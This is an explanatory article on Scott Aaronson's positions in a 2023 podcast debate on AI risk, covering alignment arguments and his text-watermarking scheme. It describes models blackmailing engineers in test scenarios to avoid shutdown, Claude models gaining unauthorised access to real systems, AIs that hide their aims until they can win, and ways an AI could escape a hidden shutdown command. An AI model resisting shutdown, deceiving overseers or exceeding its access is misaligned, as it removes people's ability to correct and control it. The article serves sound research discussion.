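# Scott Aaronson's views in the 2023 Coleman Hughes roundtable on AI risk

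## The roundtable and Aaronson's uncertainty about catastrophe

In "Will AI Destroy Us?", a 2023 episode of the podcast *Conversations with Coleman*, the writer Coleman Hughes questioned three guests about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had studied those dangers for about twenty years. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur who has long criticized language models, the programs that learn to write by predicting the next word of a text. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work on quantum computing. He was then on leave from the university to work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. All three accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky was close to certain that it would, Marcus thought extinction unlikely, and Aaronson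 declined to predict.

The four held the conversation online about a month before its release. Metacast's podcast listing, *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023), gives the release date as 28 July and the length as 91 minutes. Aaronson posted a transcript on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, the day after the release (*Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson 2023). He used a script to pull the automatic subtitles from YouTube, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, turn them into readable dialogue, and corrected the result by hand. Readers caught a few remaining errors, including a question from Hughes attributed to Marcus.

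Aaronson was new to the subject. When OpenAI approached him in the spring of 2022, he was sceptical at first, he told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, because he had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, and then left it for quantum computing. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E changed his mind, as did his sense that AI safety was becoming a field where a researcher could make visible progress. In his June 2022 post *OpenAI!*, he announced a year's leave to think about the theoretical foundations of AI safety. By the time of the roundtable, the leave had grown to two years.

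Aaronson went to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users want, including in situations they did not foresee. The guests mostly argued about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, before anyone had solved alignment.

Yudkowsky argued that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them. Training produces vast tables of numbers that nobody can read, so nobody can choose what the finished system will want. If engineers keep making such systems smarter, he said, one will eventually surpass humanity without caring about it either way, and people will die as a side effect, because they use up resources or might build a rival AI. He considered this certain with present technology, unless his whole model was mistaken, and thought there would be no second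 attempt after the first serious failure. He proposed a treaty that would confine AI chips to licensed, monitored data centres and forbid training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and said its backers should be ready to use force to destroy an illicit data centre.

Marcus agreed that machines will outsmart people, in ten years or perhaps a thousand, but saw no reason why they would want anything that leads to human extinction. He also thought it would be very hard to kill a whole species. He worried about lesser catastrophes, which could come from giving unreliable systems too much power when nobody knows how to make them do what people intend. He wanted governments to start drafting treaties early, in case they were needed.

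### What Aaronson would and would not predict

Aaronson said that catastrophes were possible, whether or not they went as far as extinction, and that humanity's dealings with AI would largely define the century. He was "pretty agnostic" about whether the change would be good or bad and about what an AI would want. He said that if he had tried to predict the present twenty years earlier, he would have got much of it wrong, as would almost everyone else, including the other guests. For 2043, he could imagine an AI that wants to replace humanity with something better, one that keeps people as pets, and one that goes on helping them like a much stronger ChatGPT. He thought all of these were worth considering.

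He had made the point more fully to Filan. He said that after 25 years in quantum computing, a tiny corner of the intellectual world, he still could not predict what its researchers would discover in a few years, and he was even less able to predict what AI would do to civilisation over a century.

This argument from past error justifies discounting confident forecasts, but it does not show in which direction the next error will be. The surprises Aaronson had in mind were mostly cases of AI advancing faster than people expected. In *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, a post from spring 2023, he recalled an interview in which Yudkowsky, asked about the flaws in his own position, answered in effect that he had not been pessimistic enough.

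Although Aaronson was agnostic about catastrophe, he thought people should be extremely worried about the intentions of a superintelligence, as chimpanzees should have been about the first humans. He added that chimpanzees survive today only because humans allow it. He called this a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which was that everybody dies if AI development simply continues on its present line. But Aaronson also argued that if a future "GPT-10" turned out to be the first hostile superintelligence, GPT-9 would already be in wide use, and people could turn it against GPT-10. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with humans. Aaronson did not know, and said that perhaps it wouldn't. He objected to treating the answer as settled, and said that Yudkowsky's certainty was where he would "really get off the train". Marcus said the same of himself.

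Yudkowsky replied that he was asking listeners only to accept that a person might reach more extreme probabilities after thinking about the problem for another couple of decades, and not to treat this as an anomaly. He was not asking anyone to adopt his own probabilities on the spot.

Long study often makes a specialist more certain than an outsider, and rightly so. But people can also become certain by elaborating one picture until they lose sight of the alternatives, and it is hard to tell from the inside which has happened. Aaronson told Filan that scientific progress takes either a clear mathematical theory or data, since a researcher needs something external that can show when an idea is wrong. In his closing words at the roundtable, he said that MIRI had spent its twenty years with neither. He also gave Yudkowsky "eternal credit" for raising the issue so early. Yudkowsky was right that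 alignment would matter, but his being right about that offers much weaker support for a near-certain forecast of catastrophe.

### The argument with his readers

Aaronson commented only briefly on the episode itself. In his introduction to the transcript, he remarked that he and Marcus sometimes sided against Yudkowsky, he and Yudkowsky sometimes sided against Marcus, and the other two occasionally sided against him. The discussion of probabilities continued among the post's 92 comments.

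A reader called ExPhysProf complained that all three guests imagined a superintelligence as an extrapolated modern human, and doubted that humanity would respond to a danger in time anyway. Aaronson replied that he had repeatedly stressed his "radical uncertainty" about what such an AI would want, while trying not to let uncertainty become an excuse for complacency. Aaronson also argued that if people were bound to be complacent, that was one more reason to rouse them.

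ExPhysProf then argued that people can no more imagine a superintelligence's interests than a chimpanzee could imagine a human's interest in an abstract problem of computer science. The reader said that among all the notions such a mind might have, the decision to destroy humanity has "measure zero", meaning that a random draw has zero probability of landing on it. The reader gave infinitely more weight to the possibility that AI would help humanity through the climate crisis.

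Aaronson asked how anyone totally ignorant of an alien mind could know so exactly what it would not do. The AI could remove people as a by-product of remaking the world for some other purpose, without setting out to kill them. He added that he kept putting the reverse question to Yudkowsky, who was just as sure that the measure was close to one. He had already argued about this with the same reader that spring, when ExPhysProf held that a hypothesis without evidence has measure zero. Aaronson replied that anyone can claim to have "no evidence" for a new thing by defining the class of comparable cases narrowly enough, as sceptics of the aeroplane did by ruling that birds did not count.

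Another commenter, GullibleCynic, suggested that Yudkowsky's case resembles the argument for entropy. Far more possible goals lead to doom than to human flourishing, so a system whose goals nobody can set will almost surely end up with a bad one. Ilio answered that Yudkowsky is right if the AI is drawn at random from all possible neural networks of a given size, but that ExPhysProf is right if it is drawn from the AIs that survive appropriate testing.

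Aaronson's reply is the most careful thing he wrote in the thread. Write G for the set of possible goals and D for those whose pursuit would wipe people out. The counting argument takes the danger to be the share of G that falls in D. Aaronson thought the relevant quantity was a conditional probability:

Pr(goal in D | the system is intelligent enough to pursue goals at all, and people made it intelligent by methods they know)

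The two numbers can differ greatly. Almost no random strings of letters are English sentences, yet a trained language model produces English nearly every time. So the counting argument fails as it stands. Ilio's alternative also has a gap, because Yudkowsky had argued on the podcast that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well under test and wait. Aaronson gave no value for the conditional probability and was sceptical of anyone, on any side, who claimed to know it or to find it obvious.

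### Two per cent, and five worlds

Aaronson had been more willing to give figures a few months earlier. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". The answers he hoped for included the true quantum theory of gravity and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

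Many readers took the 0.02 for a forecast. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson distinguished it from a forecast, then gave a forecast that happened to match. He estimated a 2% chance, roughly, that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or even higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had put the chance of any existential catastrophe in the coming century, including nuclear war and climate change, far above 2%. He expected AI to play some part in whatever happened, because it would be woven into everything.

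A commenter on the February post thought Aaronson's 2% estimate was incompatible with agnosticism, and that anyone so uncertain should put the risk at 0.3 or more. Agnosticism doesn't require 0.3 in particular, but the objection has merit. The probability of doom must be at least the probability that Yudkowsky's account is right multiplied by the probability of doom if it is, and on that account the second factor is close to one. A total of 2% therefore implies no more than about 2% credence in Yudkowsky's account, which is a firm opinion. Such firmness fits badly with the "unbelievably enormous error bars" that Aaronson described at the roundtable, where he gave no number. He had warned in March that any such figure might rest on other made-up numbers, and his July position is easier to defend if he had quietly dropped the 2%.

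In the March post, Aaronson did argue for optimism. Yudkowsky's case relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson agreed that this was possible but argued that it would not happen easily. He said that education has improved people's aims as well as their abilities, and that in the Second World War the more moral side drew the better minds. But all of this evidence comes from humans, who start out with some sympathy that education can widen. Aaronson anticipated this objection and replied that ChatGPT has no single fixed goal either, so future systems may not resemble the paperclip maker.

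In April Aaronson dropped numbers altogether. *Five Worlds of AI*, a post he wrote with the computer scientist Boaz Barak, described five possible futures and expressly assigned no probabilities to them. Its model was a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo on five possible worlds in complexity theory.

| World | What happens | What regulation could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls and AI's effects stay limited | Little of importance |
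| Futurama | AI remains a tool and brings a revolution like the industrial one, mostly for good | Widen access, require trials before mass release, thwart bad actors |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology brings surveillance, job losses and deeper inequality | Prevent it, by keeping power from concentrating in a few hands |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves and treat people as benevolent gods would | Nothing needed, except perhaps to speed things up |
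| Paperclipalypse | AIs improve themselves and humanity dies out | Almost nothing, short of a worldwide shutdown under military enforcement |

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the last world does not require a single obsessive goal. A mind with a thousand small desires would be just as deadly if a tenth of them required using up the nearby galaxies and none required happy humans. Barak answered that a thousand insatiable goals are much the same as one. He doubted that AIs would have them, since any mind facing an uncertain future has reason to conserve things it may later need. They disagreed about how common the set D is among the goals that training really produces. Aaronson would say in July that nobody had good grounds for a confident answer to that question.

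### Research, a halt, or neither

Aaronson drew one practical conclusion from his uncertainty, which was that more research should be done. He told ExPhysProf that the case for studying why AIs fail to do what people want does not depend on first settling the "doom measure", because the work would help with both today's misuse and any later threat to human survival. This argument is sound, but Yudkowsky also wanted the research. They disagree about whether AI development should continue while it is done. Yudkowsky wanted the research done on systems at the level of GPT-4, with nobody building anything stronger in the meantime.

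In his April 2023 post *AI safety*, Aaronson explained why he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote that he was full of worry, and also of "metaworry", the fear that he was worrying about the wrong things. He thought a pause was urgent if the assumptions of Yudkowsky's camp were right, but he did not yet share them. He did not know how to think about the likelihood of a sudden jump from harmless systems to lethal ones. He also thought a pause might lead to faster and more disruptive progress later. At the roundtable he added that threatening air strikes on data centres could cause a catastrophe in the course of preventing one. His favourite cautionary example was the campaign against nuclear power. Its activists felt sure they were saving the world but, in his account, they entrenched the use of the fossil fuels that are now heating it.

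These are good reasons against being sure that a halt is right, but weaker reasons for going ahead. Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, a risk nobody would accept from any other technology. Aaronson counters that AI is at least as likely to save humanity, but that is a weaker argument against a temporary halt, which would mostly postpone the benefit. The permanent loss would be AI's protection against disasters that strike during the delay. If, for illustration, other causes posed a 20% risk of existential catastrophe over the century, spread evenly, a ten-year halt would expose humanity to a risk of roughly 2% that AI might have partly averted, in order to remove, at best, a 2% risk from AI itself. Small changes to any of these guesses would change whether a halt reduces the overall risk.

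Wide uncertainty supports research but does not settle whether to halt. Aaronson's preference for proceeding "with extreme caution" also depends on a premise he stated in the April post, that people could presumably recognise an only slightly dangerous AI as such before it was too late.

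## Whether alignment allows more than one try

Yudkowsky denied that premise at the roundtable. His one-try argument, which concludes that alignment has to succeed at the first attempt, has three premises:

1. AI capability keeps rising. Engineers will go on pushing as long as nothing has killed them, and Yudkowsky saw no obvious point at which progress has to stop.
2. A capable enough AI hides its aims until it can win. Before then it gains more by cooperating than by giving itself away.
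3. The first such failure is final, because nobody survives to learn from it.

Much of his pessimism comes from the third premise. He said that with fifty years and unlimited retries, alignment would be an ordinary scientific problem and humanity would probably solve it.

The second premise depends on the AI having aims to hide. Yudkowsky thought training for ability produces such aims as a by-product. Natural selection rewarded only reproductive success, yet it produced animals that want many things, because wanting things is an effective way of getting them. Marcus objected that a very intelligent machine need not be malicious or duplicitous, and Yudkowsky answered that indifference would be enough.

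### Solving smaller problems first

Aaronson said that scientists usually make progress on enormous problems by breaking off smaller and smaller ones until they reach one they can solve, as he had seen in his own field. He admitted that there might not be enough time to approach alignment this way.

Aaronson told Filan that work on the safety of language models resembled work on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has settled that question, but researchers have solved many problems that seem to lie on any route to the answer, without learning how much of the route remains.

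Aaronson chose his smaller problems by his rule that a science needs data or a mathematical theory. In his November 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment*, he divided people worried about AI into an "Orthodox" branch around Yudkowsky and MIRI and a "Reform" branch that included himself. In his account, the Orthodox branch feared most that an AI would go from seeming harmless to murderous within hours or days, and it had little interest in studying existing systems. The Reform branch feared a slow disaster that informed people would see coming decades ahead, and it studied existing systems because little else could show which safety ideas worked. Aaronson (2023) offered the motto "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" in a talk of the same name six months after the post.

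The rule explains why Aaronson grew hopeful as Yudkowsky despaired. He had known Yudkowsky's views since about 2006 and could find no principle that ruled them out, but he saw no way to work on them. Reasoning about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do seemed to him close to theology. Researchers had made progress in quantum computing for decades without useful machines because they had an exact theory, and in deep learning without a theory because they had masses of data. Alignment researchers had neither until powerful language models arrived. The same models convinced Yudkowsky that capability was getting far ahead of alignment. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, was much more controllable than GPT-4. Aaronson told Filan that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions" on the value of safety research.

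In a comment on Aaronson's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to several of the contrasts. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often allowed about six months for the dangerous transition, and Kokotajlo himself expected a few months to a few years. He agreed that it was hard to get feedback from reality on this problem, and said this was exactly why the Orthodox were pessimistic. He asked how studying an image generator's failures could show which methods would align an AI that might be deceiving its makers.

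This is a serious difficulty for Aaronson's rule. Researchers can learn from data that they are wrong about the systems they have, but if the second premise is true, the same data will mislead them about the system that matters.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that MIRI had tried smaller problems, such as designing an agent that switches between two goals when someone presses a button. The agent must not try to cause or prevent the press, and it must want any copy it builds of itself to obey the button too. The agent has a reason to prevent the press if it expects to do better under its first goal, and to cause it if it expects to do better under its second. A designer can add a bonus that makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. But then the agent loses nothing if the button stops working, so it has no reason to build one into its copy. Yudkowsky said the problem was still open.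 Aaronson replied that he was glad MIRI had worked on it, but that if MIRI itself thought its path had failed, many people should be trying many other paths.

Below the transcript, a reader called Ted asked how far research on present harms, such as biased output, overlaps with research on keeping AI from killing people. Aaronson saw a lot of overlap. He thought that solving near-term problems, where researchers can see whether they are succeeding, was one of the only ways to build the knowledge needed for long-term ones. He added that partisans of both kinds of research might disagree. Yudkowsky did disagree, having said on the podcast that language models might stop making things up by 2025 and a superintelligence might still kill everyone, because these "weren't the same problem".

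Aaronson had argued to Filan that if today's systems develop continuously into a truly dangerous one, today's safety methods should develop in a similar way into the ones people will need. If the systems don't develop continuously, he suggested, there may be less to worry about. This second claim is doubtful, since a sudden jump to a dangerous system would also break the continuity, and it would make matters worse. Aaronson accepted this elsewhere in the same interview, saying that after an abrupt jump to AIs that were secretly plotting, "it sounds like we're doomed".

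Even if solving the small problems leads to solving the large one, researchers may finish too late. Yudkowsky said that people can also make progress in doomed worlds, on watermarking (hidden signals that mark AI-written text) or on reading a network's internals, so the possibility of progress proves little. Suppose that alignment needs R more years of research and that a dangerous AI is T years away. A year of work at the present pace reduces both numbers by one, so if R was larger than T, it still is. Only faster research or slower AI development changes the outcome. Aaronson joked that researchers just needed to delay the apocalypse by at least a year for every year of research. That would be enough, since R would fall while T did not. Yudkowsky asked what such a delay would look like if it was not a moratorium. "Well, I don't know!" Aaronson said. "That's why it's research." He also asked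 whether Yudkowsky would have people not try, and Yudkowsky repeated his proposal to stop at GPT-4. Aaronson said "OK", and the conversation moved on without answering the question of speed.

### Whether small failures come first

If people get only one attempt at alignment and failure destroys all life, Aaronson said, "then I think that we're screwed". Marcus agreed, but both denied that anyone knows the condition to be true.

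How many tries alignment allows may depend partly on how people build AI. In his November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson compared an AI that designs its own successors to a rocket that nobody can steer once it has left the atmosphere. He said there might be only one chance to get that AI's values right. He was therefore wary of such systems and wanted people to judge each new AI before building the next.

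Hughes suggested that the first AI slightly smarter than people might kill at most five people, and that everyone would then learn to prevent worse. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic nobody would ever steal a large sum, because you could hand people five dollars, see whether they stole it, and then trust the honest ones with a billion. Aaronson answered that anyone who stole a billion had probably been dishonest earlier in life, and that unfortunately nobody had acted on that dishonesty in time.

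Aaronson's answer shows that there are usually warnings, but the thief in his example still got the billion. Repeated attempts help only if people notice the small offences and respond to them. Yudkowsky replied with his second premise, which implies that a clever enough AI would commit no small offences.

Aaronson expected the ability to deceive to grow gradually, like every other ability of these models. He told Filan about asking GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The model's program included a condition called "not five", which showed about a preschooler's talent for deceit. He expected models to reach a schoolchild's level next, with time to study it. He compared the process to using an old shower that runs cold for a while after you turn the tap. You have to turn it far enough to feel some warmth, then slow down before the water scalds you.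 The comparison also shows how this approach could fail, because the shower is dangerous if the heat arrives long after you turn the tap.

Small failures have occurred. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents the AI company reported that July, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for a test, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It changed its practices within about a month.

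So far, AIs have misbehaved, people have survived, and engineers have made repairs, as Aaronson described. But Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier reports on its models, and knowing about them had not prevented the incidents. These failures were also clumsy, and a more capable system's might not be. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who studies what neural networks compute internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that one of the company's newest models was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who rely on reading that reasoning may therefore catch less, and deceit could become harder to see even if it develops gradually.

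In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson had described a more developed version of his suggestion that people might turn a widely used GPT-9 against a hostile GPT-10. Researchers including Paul Christiano, a former student of his, had proposed building up trust in layers. Once people are confident that one AI is not deceiving them, they use it to check the next, more powerful one, with humans making the final judgement each time. Yudkowsky's question about why GPT-9 would side with humans applies to the first layer, because if people were wrong to trust it, the mistake would carry over into every later check.

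Yudkowsky himself described how an early AI might help. If GPT-9 expected GPT-10 to have different goals from its own, it would have a reason to oppose GPT-10, though no reason to serve humans afterwards. It might warn people not to build later AIs, although Yudkowsky said he would be surprised and amused to see this happen. It might also try to seize power too early and fail. Aaronson said that if people do get several tries, with AIs that attempt a takeover and bungle it, they should at least make sure of succeeding in that world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a world was possible and would be good to live in. He thought the right response to the first bungled attempt was to shut everything down.

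By 2026 AI systems were doing some of the work Aaronson had in mind for GPT-9. For *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models on its own, and for all ten it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. An AI can therefore help repair faults that people know how to measure. But Yudkowsky asked about a fault that the stronger system conceals and that the helper may also conceal.

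### Whether trained good behaviour is a "fig leaf"

The guests also disagreed about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of making language models behave. People rate a model's answers, and engineers use the ratings to adjust the model. Aaronson explained that hundreds of contractors had rated tens of thousands of outputs, marking those that were offensive or gave dangerous advice. Marcus had called GPT-4 amoral, but Aaronson said that the training gave it at least a semblance of morality, and that nobody knew how far this would carry over to new situations. He said Yudkowsky treated it as obvious that this semblance was just a "fig leaf" in a powerful enough AI. Marcus sided with Yudkowsky.

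Marcus offered jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, as evidence. GPT-4 refused to explain how to build a bomb, but might help if the user asked for a realistic play in which a character builds one. Aaronson thought many such requests would be morally ambiguous for a person too. Yudkowsky declined to use the evidence, though it seemed to favour his side. He said jailbreaks worked because the models were stupid, and that engineers would fix the problem: "The AI that kills everyone will know the difference." He thought any clever system could learn what people reward, since that is a matter of fact. He asked whether it would also come to care, and do what its operators want when they cannot see it, and his default prediction was "obviously not".

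If he is right, good test results are very weak evidence. Compare an AI that cares about what people want with one that pretends to:

Pr(cares | passes) / Pr(pretends | passes) = [Pr(passes | cares) / Pr(passes | pretends)] × [Pr(cares) / Pr(pretends)]

An AI that is good enough at pretending to care passes nearly every test, as does one that really cares. The first ratio on the right is then close to one, so passing barely changes the odds.

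Aaronson made a related point in his 2023 talk, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards, so every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". Similarly, an AI's good behaviour in tests fits both "behaves well" and "behaves well until it can win". Aaronson thought the solution lay in sparsity, a preference for rules with few parts, which deep learning partly enforces. But a deceptive AI may not need an extra rule telling it to behave well until it can win. That behaviour could follow from one simple goal and the ability to plan.

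Engineers can at least measure how far training carries over in present systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

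They then tried examples quite different from the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

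These results suggest that the effects of training can extend beyond the cases used in it. The tests were still informative, because a model that blackmails in most trials is not concealing much. But the same experiments support Yudkowsky's warning. Training on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warned that this makes problems harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

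Lindsey reported in December 2026 that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Aaronson was right in 2023 to call generalisation an open question. Researchers now know that generalisation depends heavily on the training method, but they have not tested it on a system able to do what Yudkowsky fears.

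### Theory in place of a second try

If people cannot learn from a failed attempt, they need some way to rule out failure beforehand, and Aaronson's rule allows for mathematics when data are unavailable. He had already looked for suitable mathematics, and in his 2022 lecture he described "Minesweeper learning", named after the computer game in which one wrong click ends the game. A learner has to work out which questions are safe to ask, then use the answers to find more safe questions. Playing Minesweeper perfectly was already known to be computationally very hard, and Aaronson did not know whether the idea would help AI safety. It captures the third premise, that one mistake is fatal, but leaves out the second, because the numbers on a Minesweeper board are always true.

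After leaving OpenAI, Aaronson started a group in Austin to apply theoretical computer science to alignment. In October 2025 he told a workshop of the UK's AI safety institute, in a talk titled *Theory and AI Alignment*, that the field had made amazing progress, but almost all of it by trying things and seeing what worked. He raised the fear that such methods will stop working "when we're up against a superintelligence". After several years he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do about this, only a collection of promising problems.

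In one proposal, which resembles MIRI's switch, engineers might use cryptography to hide a secret shutdown command in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that even the model could not find it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that people can plant such undetectable commands in some kinds of model, though other researchers have since found technical problems with the paper. Aaronson pointed out that an AI could easily escape the command without finding it, either by wrapping itself in code that blocks anything resembling a shutdown or by training a second AI that has the same goals and no hidden command. MIRI had met the same obstacle when it asked for an agent that would build the switch into its copies.

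Another problem, from Christiano, concerns a neural network that turns 2n bits of input into n numbers. Suppose that disaster means all n numbers are negative. If each number is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others, a random input is disastrous with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so a random network should have about 2ⁿ disastrous ones, and it is very unlikely to have none. Christiano conjectured that whenever a network has no disastrous inputs, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly and that shows, with perhaps 99% confidence, that the network is not random.

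That kind of evidence bears directly on the one-try argument because nobody can test every input to a large network. Aaronson doubted the conjecture. He suspected that when a network has no disastrous inputs, the reason is usually inscrutable. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, had settled only the preliminary question of which kinds of random network behave irregularly enough for the conjecture to make sense.

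He also said alignment can be seen as a problem of generalisation. Any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it loves humans. In the 1980s, theorists proved conditions under which a system that does well on its training examples will do well on new examples of the same kind, but they have hardly any theorems about examples of a different kind. Two years after the roundtable, Aaronson still lacked a theory that might answer Yudkowsky, though he had the data that made him hopeful.

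### Why he rejected the moratorium

Yudkowsky thought a worldwide halt was the only option because alignment allows only one try. His treaty relied on the threat of force because countries might not sign if they expected someone else to cheat. He thought a partial ban would not be enough, because a superintelligence anywhere is "everyone's last problem".

Aaronson feared that air strikes could bring on a catastrophe and said he was "not ready to go there" yet, though he could imagine a threat so imminent that people would have to intervene. His 2022 post had raised the same fear about drastic acts meant to stop anyone from ever building a hostile AI. Kokotajlo replied that the Orthodox shared the fear but expected someone to build such an AI if nobody acted. He also noted that states already look for secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes and pressure them to stop.

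Aaronson told Filan that restraint would be very hard to sustain while the danger remained abstract, because Google, Facebook or the Chinese government would build whatever OpenAI declined to build. He would rather accept some misuse than an authoritarian crackdown on what people do with their own computers. Once AI was clearly causing deaths, he thought, much stronger restrictions would be both justified and politically possible. He acknowledged that this approach makes sense only if humanity survives the first serious harm and can respond, and he believed it would. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's second and third premises has to act before any such harm occurs.

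## Aaronson's work at OpenAI: marking AI-written text

Hughes asked Aaronson what a safety researcher does day to day. Aaronson said his main project at OpenAI was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of words that later shows which model wrote a text. He said the clearest concrete harm from GPT so far was that tens of millions of students had used it to cheat on their assignments. The watermark could not withstand every attack, but he thought OpenAI might deploy it before long. OpenAI did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, after Google and Anthropic had adopted closely related schemes.

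In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson named other misuses, such as flooding blogs with propaganda or imitating someone's writing style to incriminate them. Most misuses he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement, so a watermark would hinder most of them. He had also wanted a project that theoretical computer science could help with and that OpenAI could apply to existing systems, and had feared there wouldn't be one.

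OpenAI could instead have stored everything GPT wrote and searched the archive later. Aaronson objected that confirming whether GPT wrote a given text might reveal how other people had been using it. An archive would also contain text that has only one likely form, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, and a match with such text would not show that GPT wrote the copy being checked.

### Choosing words with a secret key

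A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to each of about 100,000 possible tokens, and the company's server draws one at random. Aaronson changed only how the server draws the token, without altering the probabilities.

His scheme uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token i, the server applies the function to the candidate and the few tokens before it, and gets a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gave that candidate the probability pᵢ, the server picks the token with the largest value of

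rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

An unlikely token has a large exponent, which pushes its value towards zero, so the server picks it only if its r is high. Suppose the model gives two tokens the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If their r's are 0.6 and 0.5, their values are 0.48 and 0.10, and the server picks the first token. If the r's are 0.3 and 0.9, the values are 0.18 and 0.70, and it picks the second.

Each token still comes up as often as the model intended. The value of token i falls below x when rᵢ is below x^pᵢ, and since rᵢ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this has probability x^pᵢ. The values of all the other tokens fall below x with probability x^(1−pᵢ), because the other probabilities add up to 1−pᵢ. Adding up the chances that token i wins at each possible x gives

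Pr(token i wins) = ∫₀¹ pᵢ x^(pᵢ−1) · x^(1−pᵢ) dx = ∫₀¹ pᵢ dx = pᵢ

When Anthropic announced a similar kind of watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, John Gruber, a prominent blogger on Apple, objected that it would spoil the writing. He found it "patently offensive" that anything but his own needs should influence text written for him. In a second post he conceded that the quality might survive, but he thought this highly unlikely because he did not see how word choice could carry a signal without affecting the meaning. When a reader raised the objection in the comments on Aaronson's blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson called Gruber an "ignoramus", at least on this topic. Aaronson said there had never been an original document for the watermark to damage, only "a cloud of probabilities" from which the server had to draw something.

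The calculation above supports Aaronson. Another commenter, H. Squash, explained the mistake more charitably. Some watermarks push a model towards a secret list of favoured words, which changes the probabilities and can lower quality, and Gruber had linked to a demonstration of one. Claude's watermark changes only the source of the randomness, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Google had tested the same technique on some Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

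The scheme can make answers less varied, however. The same key and preceding tokens always give the same r's, so a user who asks one question twenty times may keep getting the same answer. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir fixed this by having the server draw tokens in the ordinary way until the text contains enough randomness, then use that opening, which will practically never recur, as an extra input to the function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then tell marked from unmarked text without the key, however many answers someone collects.

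### Detecting the watermark

Anyone with the key can recompute the r of every token in a finished text, because the function needs only the key and the tokens themselves. A reader called hwold wondered how this could work, since the model's probabilities depend on a prompt that the detector never sees. Aaronson replied that this was, in a sense, the main technical problem his scheme had solved. The detector does not need the probabilities because it checks only whether the r's are higher than chance would make them. It adds up

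ln(1/(1−r))

over all the tokens. In ordinary text each r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the terms average exactly 1. In marked text, the winning value at each step is also equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (All the values fall below x with probability x.) If the winning value is x and the chosen token had probability p, the token's r is x^p. With two equally likely tokens, r is therefore the square root of x, which tends to be high, and the terms average 1.5. If the model was certain of a token, p is 1 and r is just x. That token adds 1 on average, as it would in ordinary text, and so carries no signal.

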